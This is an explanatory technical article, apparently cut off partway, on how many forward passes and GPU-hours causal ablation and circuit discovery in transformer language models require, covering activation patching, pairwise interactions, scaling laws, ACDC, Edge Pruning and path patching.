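# The computational cost of causal ablation for circuit analysis in large language models

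## What is a causal ablation, and what does circuit analysis do with it?

Causal ablation is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher disables one part of the network, or replaces its output with something uninformative, then runs the network again on the same input and records how much the result changes. Circuit analysis uses many such ablations to isolate a small set of parts, called a circuit, that accounts for one behaviour of a language model. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains neural networks by their internal computations as well as their inputs and outputs. Circuit analysis can take a lot of compute because every ablation requires a new run of the model, and a large model has many parts and far more pairs of parts.

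### Transformers and the cost of a run

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that the model updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a weighted combination of what the stream holds there to the current one. The MLP treats each position separately and passes its vector through a large bank of nonlinear units, the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some normalisation steps, as a plain sum:

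h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

The residual stream is a sum in which each component's output (its activation) is a separate term. This makes ablation practical, because a researcher can replace one term with another. The effect is harder to predict, because every later head and MLP is a nonlinear function of the whole stream. Computing the effect exactly requires running the rest of the model again.

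Ablation needs only forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to logits, and it takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, because each parameter (a learned weight) is used in one multiplication and one addition. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million parameters, so a 15-token prompt takes under 4 billion operations. A backward pass goes through the same computation in reverse to get gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation or weight. It takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, because it needs two matrix products for each weight matrix, one for the gradient at the layer's input and one for the gradient of the weights.

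### One ablation, step by step

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the model should continue with "Bob", the name that has occurred only once. The usual output score is the logit difference, the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". The paper reports an average of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

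To ablate a head, the researcher also needs a contrasting prompt with the same grammar but without the information that solves the task. Three unrelated names do this: "Carol and Dan went to the store, Erin gave a book to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the clean prompt (Alice and Bob) and record the logit difference.
2. Run the contrasting prompt and save the output of every head.
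3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the saved one. Let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference between "Bob" and "Alice" once more.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did this for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Ablating head 6 in layer 8 (L8H6, counting from zero) caused the largest drop in the logit difference, 1.21. That head's output keeps later heads from copying the repeated name. The earlier figure of 3.56 comes from a different sample of prompts, so the comparison is approximate, but the ablation lowers the logit difference from roughly 3.6 to 2.3, and the odds from 35 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Ablating some heads has the opposite effect. Removing L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, because that head works against the correct name.

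Steps 1 and 2 run once per pair of prompts, and their results apply to every head. Each additional head requires one more forward pass, which is the natural unit for measuring how much compute ablation uses.

The replacement can also go the other way, as in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which starts from the contrasting prompt and restores one clean activation at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that removing a component tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring one tests whether it is enough by itself. For example, removing L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, but restoring it in the contrasting run changes the difference by only −0.02. The restored signal is of little use there because the later heads have neither Alice nor Bob to copy.

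### What goes in the component's place

Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of prompts. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt. When that prompt is a matched contrast, as in the steps above, resample ablation is usually called activation patching.

The choice of replacement value matters because the replacement can itself disrupt the model. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used means instead. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so if the mean were taken over those prompts, the replaced output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate that some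 name had occurred twice. They therefore averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm from inserting a value that misleads the later computation. To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model's predictions least. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from a random prompt. The best constant carries no information about the prompt either, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. For a typical component, spoofing therefore causes most of the damage measured by zero ablation.

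The result of activation patching also depends on the contrasting prompt, because the method detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Head L5H5, which responds to repeated tokens, has the second-largest effect of all 144 heads when the contrasting prompt has three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that L5H5 and the three other heads of its type drop out of the top 26 when the contrasting prompt only swaps the two names, presumably because a name still repeats in both prompts. A list of important heads is therefore specific to the contrasting prompt used, and effects measured with different replacements are not interchangeable.

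### Nodes and edges

The ablations so far act on a node, replacing a component's output for every later component at once. An edge is the connection from one component, the sender, to one later component, the receiver. Ablating an edge changes only what the receiver gets from the sender. Because the stream is additive, the researcher can subtract the sender's output from the receiver's input and add the replacement, leaving every other input unchanged. For example, ablating the edge from L8H6 to the name-copying head L9H9 tests whether L8H6 acts on the answer through L9H9 or by another route.

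Wang and colleagues used a closely related technique, path patching, to work backwards through the model. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on towards the input. Edge ablation gives more detail than node ablation, but there are far more edges than nodes to test because almost every component has an edge to every later one.

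### Single effects and pair interactions

The single effect of component i, written Δ(i), is the output score of the intact model minus the score with i ablated. It is positive when the component helps. (Some works subtract in the other order, which flips the sign.) For two components, Δ(i and j) is the drop when both are ablated in the same run, and the pair interaction is whatever the two single effects leave unexplained:

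I(i,j) = Δ(i and j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model scores 4.0, that ablating A gives 3.0 and that ablating B gives 3.5. Then Δ(A) = 1.0 and Δ(B) = 0.5. These two numbers do not settle what happens when both are gone:

| Relation between A and B | Score with both ablated | Δ(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B works only through A | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
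| Each partly covers for the other | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.5 |

In GPT-2 small, the joint effect of two ablations can be smaller or larger than the sum of their single effects. On IOI, attention heads L8H6 and L5H5 have single effects of 1.21 and 1.08, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of −0.50 between them. L8H6 passes on a signal that L5H5 helps to produce, so ablating one leaves the other with less to contribute. The interaction can be positive in a second task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 has an effect of 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 has an effect of 0.517, and ablating both has an effect of 1.107. The interaction, which single ablations would not reveal, is +0.216, nearly a fifth of the joint effect.

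The same bookkeeping extends to a set S of any size:

Δ(S) = sum of all Δ(i) + sum of all I(i,j) + terms for triples and larger groups

An additive model keeps only the first sum. Anyone who ranks components by their individual effects and then removes the lowest-ranked ones together assumes this model, whether or not they have tested it on any pair.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that carries out some behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues includes 26 of the 144 heads. In outline, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others (including L8H6) suppress that name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

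To test whether a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, a property called faithfulness. For the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance.

That percentage depends on all the choices described above, so it means little without the procedure behind it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept the same 26 heads but used resample ablation on the others, and they replaced or kept each head at all token positions, where the original test treated positions separately. The drop was 1.44, about three times as large as in the original test. Whether a test keeps nodes or edges can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70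 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They scored each circuit twice, once keeping every outgoing edge of its sending components and once keeping only the edges in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the first, looser test.

A circuit can pass even a strict test while missing part of the model's mechanism. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and either one suffices, a circuit containing only one of them passes. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they ablated all three name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. They therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay close when the same heads are removed from both. A full check requires trying every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads already have 67 million subsets, so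 they tested only some of them. Random subsets showed no serious mismatch, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, 87% of the original logit difference. Ablating whole groups of heads thus showed that the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete, although it is faithful on average.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

The literature on reducing the compute needed for ablation uses "second-order" for two different quantities. Both come from approximating the output score with its gradient and a curvature term, which captures how the gradient changes. When only one component's activation changes, the curvature term corrects the estimate of that component's own effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses "second-order" in this sense for its correction to attribution patching, a method that estimates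 single effects from a gradient. When two components' activations change together, the approximation also includes a cross term that depends on both changes, and this term is the leading part of the interaction between the pair.

Two toy scores show the difference between a curvature correction and an interaction. Let a and b be the activations of two components, both equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated. If the score is a² + b², the gradient gives an effect of 2 for ablating either component alone, but the true effect is 1. The curvature correction is therefore large, yet the interaction is zero, because ablating both lowers the score by 2, the sum of the single effects. If the score is a × b, the gradient correctly gives each single effect as 1, so no correction is needed. However, ablating both also lowers the score by 1 rather than 2, so the interaction is −1. A method that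 is second-order in the sense of correcting for curvature can therefore be very accurate about each component alone without containing any information about pairs.

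## How many forward passes do single and pairwise ablations need as models grow?

Every ablation takes its own forward pass, so ablating each of N components singly takes N passes on one prompt. Ablating every pair takes one pass for each way of choosing two components out of N:

N(N − 1)/2 ≈ N²/2

Measuring every pairwise interaction also requires the single ablations, the intact run and, for activation patching, the contrasting run. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the pairs take 10,296 passes and everything else takes 146. Single ablations make up an even smaller share of the passes in larger models.

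Researchers then repeat the whole procedure on many prompts and average the results. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that this can multiply the compute required by a large factor. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts for their head ablations, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides 10,000 IOI prompts for finding a circuit and 1,000 more for testing it. With 1,000 prompts, ablating every pair of heads takes 10.3 million passes even in GPT-2 small. Averages over fewer prompts are noisier, and among half a million pairs, noise alone will make some appear to interact strongly.

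The number of forward passes also depends on how the output is scored. The logit difference on IOI requires one short pass, since the answer is a single token. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead score an ablation by the model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, so the model has to write out 100 solutions per ablation. The counts below assume a single-token answer.

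### Attention heads in real models

A model with L layers and H heads per layer has N = L × H heads. Bair and colleagues list L and H for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, two openly available models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives them for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The last column multiplies the number of pairs by the number of parameters, since the compute needed for a forward pass is proportional to the parameter count.

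| Model | Layers × heads | N (passes for singles) | Passes for pairs | Compute for all pairs, GPT-2 small = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 10,296 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 3,300 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 × 40 | 1,920 | 1,842,240 | 20,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 13,104,640 | 720,000 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 × 128 | 16,128 | 130,048,128 | 41 million |

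Greedy search is a middle course between single and pairwise ablation. The researcher ablates each head singly, keeps the most damaging one ablated, tests each remaining head along with it, and repeats until k heads are ablated. For a model with N heads, this takes about N × k evaluations, or 5,120 to select five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The second round measures joint effects only for the 1,023 pairs that include the first head chosen.

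### Neurons, edges, features and token positions

MLP neurons are finer components than attention heads, and there are many more of them. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so its 32 layers have 458,752. Testing each neuron individually takes almost as many forward passes as testing every pair of heads, and testing every pair of neurons takes about 105 billion.

The number of edges depends on which components feed which. In the usual graph, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes, a head receives the outputs of all components in earlier layers, an MLP also receives those of the heads in its own layer, and the final output receives those of all components. Many researchers also split each edge that enters a head into three, one each for the queries, keys and values that the head computes from its input. The head compares a query with the key at each position to set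 the attention weights, then uses those weights to move the values.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,592,881 edges. Before layer ℓ (counting from zero), the residual stream contains 33ℓ + 1 terms, which are the token's starting vector and the outputs of 32 heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. These add up to 16,400 over all 32 layers. Multiplying by 32 heads and three kinds of input gives 1,574,400 edges into heads. The MLPs receive another 17,424 edges and the final output 1,057. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports "over 1.5m" edges for this model, consistent with this count.

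Most pairs of heads lie in different layers, where the earlier head can feed into the later one's query, key or value input. This gives about three edges per pair, so testing every edge individually takes about three times as many forward passes as testing every pair of heads. The two experiments measure different effects, though, because ablating an edge leaves both heads otherwise working.

These numbers increase if a researcher also wants to know where in the prompt a head acts. Ablating a head normally replaces its output at every token position, so finding where it acts requires treating each position as a separate component. With T positions, N becomes N × T and the number of pairs grows by a factor of about T². Each pass also takes about T times as much compute as a pass on one token. Total compute therefore grows as T² for single ablations and T³ for pairs, so doubling the prompt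 length multiplies the compute for a complete pairwise analysis by about eight.

The number of edges grows similarly. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) counted edges separately at each position of IOI prompts, including those that let a head read from other positions. They found an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers and heads as Llama-3.1-8B.

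| Components of Llama-3.1-8B | N | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| Heads, 15 positions counted separately | 15,360 | 118 million |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ |
| Edges | 1.59 million | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Neurons, 15 positions counted separately | 6.9 million | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| Edges, positions of an IOI prompt counted separately | 25.7 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Long prompts make even single ablations impractical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 × 10⁹ neuron nodes in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one 1,024-token prompt. Ablating each node individually would take that many forward passes, and ablating every pair would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸.

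Learned features, which are directions in a layer's activations found by a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, are harder to count. An autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at any token, and zero-ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for a layer of 500 neurons, which they count as a 20- to 50-fold reduction. If the same ratio held in Llama-3.1-8B, about 9,000 to 23,000 features would be active at each token, giving 42 to 263 million pairs. When they wrote, it was an open question whether large models allow that degree of sparsity without losing too much information.

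### How the cost grows with model size

The table of models suggests a regular pattern, and a short derivation gives its form. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) approximates the parameter count P of a Llama-type model as

P ≈ L(4d² + 3dm)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and m the number of neurons in each MLP. The first term covers the four weight matrices of the attention heads and the second the three of the MLP. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 7.8 billion. The agreement with the true figure is partly luck, since the formula omits the vocabulary tables and overcounts the attention weights, but the way it scales is what matters here.

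To complete the derivation, we assume that MLP width and depth L both grow in proportion to d, and that every head has the same size h (the length of the vectors it works with).

1. Each layer then has a number of parameters proportional to d², so P is proportional to L × d².
2. Since L grows with d, P is proportional to d³, and d to P^(1/3).
3. A layer of width d has d/h heads. The total N = L × d/h is therefore proportional to d², which is P^(2/3).
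4. The number of pairs grows as N², or P^(4/3).
5. At a fixed prompt length, one pass costs an amount proportional to P. The total compute is therefore proportional to P^(5/3) for singles and P^(7/3) for pairs.

A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much compute to run once, 46 times as much to test every head singly, and 215 times as much to test every pair of heads. The same scaling holds for neurons, because their number, L × m, also grows as d². The number of edges grows faster, roughly in proportion to N², so the compute needed to test them grows as P^(7/3) for single edges and P^(11/3) for pairs.

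The law holds fairly well within one family of models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the original LLaMA models, which range from 32 layers of 32 heads at 7 billion parameters to 80 layers of 64 heads at 65 billion. N rises fivefold across that range, against a predicted 4.4. From Llama-3.1-8B to the 405-billion-parameter version, N rises 15.8-fold against a predicted 13.7, and the number of neurons rises 14.6-fold. N exceeds the prediction in the original family because depth grew faster than width. In the newer family, depth and width both grew about fourfold but the MLPs widened only 3.7-fold, so the parameter count, and therefore the prediction, rose less than the three assumptions imply.

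When scaled up from GPT-2 small, the law's prediction for Llama-3.1-8B is more than twice the actual number of heads. The parameter count grows about 65-fold, which should take the 144 heads to about 2,300, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Most of the gap comes from head size, which is 64 in GPT-2 small (a width of 768 divided among 12 heads) and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the head size halves the prediction to about 1,160. The rest is the net effect of two smaller differences. Llama-3.1-8B is half as deep relative to its width, which lowers N, while nearly a third of GPT-2 small's parameters are in its vocabulary table, which contains no heads.

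Larger heads reduce the number of forward passes only once unless developers keep enlarging them, and in the Llama family they have not. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a head size of 128 for both the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. The smallest models can have smaller heads. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives a size of 64 for Llama-3.2-1B and 128 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the larger model has about three times the parameters but only 672 heads to the other's 512.

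### A budget in GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most language models. The budget here is for all head pairs in a model of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 100 short prompts. A first estimate from operation counts rests on these assumptions:

- The model has as many heads as Llama-3.1-8B, so the job takes 523,776 × 100, or 52.4 million, passes.
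- A prompt has 15 tokens, the length of the IOI example that Kramár and colleagues used.
- A pass takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 8 billion × 15 = 2.4 × 10¹¹.
- The hardware is one NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU with a peak of about 92 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, running at half its peak.
- The GPU processes many ablations at once, but every pass runs through all the layers.

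The total is 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations, which takes 76 hours.

Measured speeds give a similar answer. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed exact neuron ablations in Gemma-2-9B on one L40S GPU in 32-bit arithmetic. On prompts that ask for a fact, 5,664 ablations took 21.84 seconds, or 259 per second, so 52.4 million passes would take 56 hours. On IOI prompts the rate was 148 per second, which would take 99 hours. They also timed head ablations in Qwen3-8B on an H100, a faster GPU, but ran only 16 at a time. The rate was 114 per second, so the same number of passes would take 127 hours.

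Applying these rates to pairs assumes that a pass with two heads replaced takes no longer than a pass with one component replaced. This is reasonable because the replacement is a tiny part of the work in a pass. The Gemma figures combine one model's speed with another's head count, so they are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

Lower precision is much faster. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, and at 40% of that the job would take about 9 hours. But lower precision also increases rounding error. An interaction is a small difference between larger numbers, so errors that hardly affect a single effect can be larger than the interaction itself.

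Ablating head pairs at this scale is therefore affordable. At the three measured rates, it would cost about $110 to $250, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The pairs can run in parallel, so eight GPUs would finish a 56-hour job in about seven hours. With MIB's 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the same rates give 5,600 to 12,700 GPU-hours, or about $11,000 to $25,000, which is a lot to spend on studying one behaviour.

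Neuron pairs are another matter:

| Job, 100 prompts | Passes | GPU-hours at 259 passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| All heads singly | 102,400 | 0.1 |
| All head pairs | 52.4 million | 56 |
| All neurons singly | 45.9 million | 49 |
| All neuron pairs | 1.05 × 10¹³ | 11.3 million |

At the same assumed price, ablating the neuron pairs would cost more than $22 million, and one GPU would need almost 1,300 years. The estimate from operation counts is 15 million hours on the L40S and about 1.8 million on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A single prompt would still take 113,000 GPU-hours at the measured rate. The 100-prompt job would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifteenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for training its 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

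Ablating every pair of heads also takes a lot of compute once the model is large enough. Under the H100 assumptions, doing this in Llama-3.1-405B would take about 110,000 GPU-hours for 100 prompts, not counting the overhead of splitting the model across several GPUs.

### What batching and caching save

Batching means running many ablations side by side, each with its own copy of the prompt. It leaves the number of passes unchanged but makes better use of the GPU. To run one 15-token prompt through an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, an H100 reads 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.6 milliseconds. With batching, the GPU reads the weights once for all the prompts, so the time per pass falls by up to a factor of eight, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and larger batches help little. All the estimates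 above include batching. Without it, the 9-hour estimate would be about 70 hours.

Ablating a head in layer 20 changes nothing in layers 0 to 19, so the researcher can cache the residual stream from the intact run and start the ablated run at layer 20. For heads spread evenly over the layers, this skips half the computation on average.

Reusing the single ablations can save more computation for pairs. If head A is in layer 5 and head B is in layer 20, the run with both ablated is identical to the run with only A ablated until it reaches layer 20. The joint run can start from that layer if the researcher has saved the residual stream from A's single run. The later of two randomly chosen heads is, on average, two-thirds of the way through the model, so only a third of the layers need recomputing. The 76-hour estimate would fall to about 25 hours. For one prompt of 15 tokens, storing the stream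 after every layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes only about 4 megabytes in 16-bit precision, and the researcher can discard it after testing all of A's partners.

When the ablation affects only one token position, the researcher can skip the earlier positions too, since a change at token 10 cannot affect tokens 1 to 9.

All these savings divide the compute by about the same factor in small and large models, so the exponent stays at 7/3. With the same compute, a threefold saving allows testing all head pairs in a model only 1.6 times as large, because 1.6^(7/3) is about 3. Moving from head pairs to neuron pairs within Llama-3.1-8B multiplies the number of passes by 200,000.

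## How much can a smarter search over exact ablations save?

Batching and caching reduce the compute each ablation takes, but not the number of ablations. A search reduces the number by using earlier results to choose the next test, so it can skip most combinations. Skipping is unavoidable because each of N components can be either kept or removed, which gives 2^N possible circuits. For the edges of GPT-2 small, that number has nearly 10,000 digits. These searches still run the ablated model, so each measurement is exact, and their errors come mainly from the combinations they never test.

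### ACDC: one test per edge

Automated search began largely with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It usually scores a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, a measure of how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The divergence is zero when they are identical. The procedure is:

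1. Run the contrasting prompts once, save every activation, and start with the complete graph.
2. Go to the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time, from later layers to earlier ones.
3. Ablate the edge and run the model. If the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move to the next node upstream and repeat until the search reaches the input.

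ACDC takes up to one forward pass per edge per prompt. The GPT-2 small graph that Conmy and colleagues used has 32,923 edges, so a run on 200 prompts takes up to 6.6 million passes. Ablating each edge on its own would take the same number, so ACDC saves no passes. Each pass is more informative, though, because it measures an edge's effect after all the previously rejected edges have been removed. Testing every pair of edges would take 542 million passes per prompt.

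The shortest reported run took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. It used 50 IOI prompts and reduced the number of edges by nearly two-thirds by not splitting heads into queries, keys and values. All nine heads in the resulting circuit belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On the task of completing a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

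The procedure is slow on larger models. Testing 1.59 million edges in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts would take 159 million passes, or about 170 hours at the 259 passes per second measured for neuron ablations in Gemma-2-9B. Extra GPUs help less than they do with pairwise ablation because each test starts from the graph that the previous test left, so researchers can run prompts in parallel but must test edges one at a time.

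Two faster approaches have largely replaced ACDC in larger models. Gradient scores estimate the effects of all edges at once, and learned masks adjust all the keep-or-remove decisions together.

### Why the order of the tests matters

ACDC is a greedy search, meaning that it never revisits a decision. Conmy and colleagues show the consequence in a toy transformer where two heads, with outputs x and y, feed a unit that computes

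1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both heads output 1, and so does the unit. Setting either head to 0 leaves the result at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Each single effect is therefore zero, while the pair interaction is 1.

When either of two heads can produce a behaviour alone, ACDC tests one, finds no change and removes it. The behaviour now depends on the other head, so ACDC keeps it. Testing them in the reverse order keeps the first head instead, and neither order finds both. Backup heads, which take over when others fail, can create the same situation in real models. ACDC still does better than ranking heads by their individual effects, which would discard both and lose the behaviour.

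Greedy search can also keep too much. Suppose one head raises a logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Ablating either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although ablating them together would leave it unchanged.

Order also made a difference in a trained model. Conmy and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer on a task of continuing a repeated sequence, and they got better circuits when they went through the heads of each layer in increasing numerical order, even though the numbers are arbitrary labels.

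The choice of score affects which heads ACDC keeps. If the score is the logit difference, removing a head that works against the correct name, such as L10H7, looks like an improvement, so ACDC discards it. KL divergence increases when the output changes in either direction, but ACDC recovered L10H7 only at a low threshold of about 0.004. The circuit then had 443 edges and included several heads that are not in the manual circuit. The threshold also does not limit the total damage, because it applies to each removal separately. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the divergence would all pass and together add 1.

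### Learned masks

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), avoids a fixed order by making every decision adjustable at the same time. Each edge from component j to component i gets a number z(j,i) between 0 and 1, and component i receives a blend of clean and contrasting outputs:

input to i = sum over earlier j of [ z(j,i) × clean output of j + (1 − z(j,i)) × contrasting output of j ]

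A value of 1 keeps the edge and 0 ablates it. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts all the z values together. One part of the training objective keeps the KL divergence low, and another pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cut-off turns each z into 0 or 1. Running the final circuit is therefore an exact ablation, although gradients guided the search.

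The number of training steps does not have to grow with the number of edges. In GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues used 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each, or 96,000 forward and backward passes. They compared the method with ACDC on IOI prompts from 30 sentence templates, using one H100 GPU and circuits that omitted about 96.6% of the edges:

| Prompts available | ACDC: time | ACDC: KL divergence | Edge Pruning: time | Edge Pruning: KL divergence |
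|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | 46 minutes | 0.25 |
| 400 | 11.3 hours | 0.88 | 49 minutes | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | not run | – | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

The saving is about sevenfold at 200 prompts and fourteenfold at 400, and the circuits also match the model much more closely. At this size, ACDC's circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69.

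The largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The circuit for prompts with three worked examples kept 1,464 edges and answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with only an instruction kept 1,041 edges and answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

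Each of these runs used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours to find one circuit. That is about 1,120 GPU-hours, which costs about $2,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. ACDC would need up to 15 billion passes on the same 3,840 training prompts. Much of the burden is memory, because the blend requires storing every earlier component's output separately, while an ordinary run stores only their sum.

Learned masks do not solve the redundancy problem, however. If either of two heads suffices, the pressure to remove edges favours dropping one of them. Conmy and colleagues tested an older learned-mask method, Subnetwork Probing, on their toy transformer, and it too found only one of the two heads. The circuit that Edge Pruning finds also depends on its random starting point. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it from 12 starts on each of three tasks, and the circuits were about equally faithful. But most pairs of circuits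 shared only 50 to 70% of the edges that appeared in either one.

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) offers a gradient-free alternative, an evolutionary search called PATCHES. It draws a batch of random masks, runs the model with each one, and scores each mask by the number of components it keeps plus a penalty for lost performance. It then shifts the sampling towards the better masks and repeats. The search found 28 circuits, smaller than those from one-at-a-time patching, and a final greedy pass rarely removed anything more. However, it was tested on a model that produces equations from numerical data, not on a language model, and the circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs. The standard form of this search tracks how every pair of mask entries varies together, so it would have to track about a trillion numbers for the edges of Llama-3.1-8B.

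### Path patching, and pruning before it

Path patching, the method behind the IOI circuit, asks whether a sender head affects the output through a particular receiver. After one run each on the clean and contrasting prompts, a test takes two more passes:

1. Run the clean prompt with the sender's contrasting output inserted and all other heads held at their clean outputs, except the receiver. Record what the receiver now computes.
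2. Run the clean prompt again, insert only the receiver's recorded activation, and measure the logit difference.

The change is the part of the sender's effect that passes through the receiver. This differs from a pair interaction. For instance, two heads in the same layer cannot send anything to each other, but they can still interact if one compensates when the other is ablated.

As the search works backwards from the logits, every head with a large effect becomes a receiver that needs its own round of tests, so the cost depends on how many such heads there are. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, path patching found an IOI circuit of 121 heads. If each of these were a receiver once, with half of all heads upstream of it on average, the search would take about 95,000 passes per prompt, compared with 307,000 for ablating every pair of heads.

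Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce this cost with Accelerated Path Patching, which discards unpromising heads before the search begins. They adapt a pruning method called FLAP, which was designed to shrink models and scores each head from its weights and activations in a few forward passes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Prune with ordinary FLAP, choosing a stopping point from where performance drops sharply.
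2. Prune the full model again with a contrastive version, which scores heads by how much their activations differ between clean and contrasting prompts.
3. Keep every head that survived either pruning.
4. Run path patching on those heads only.

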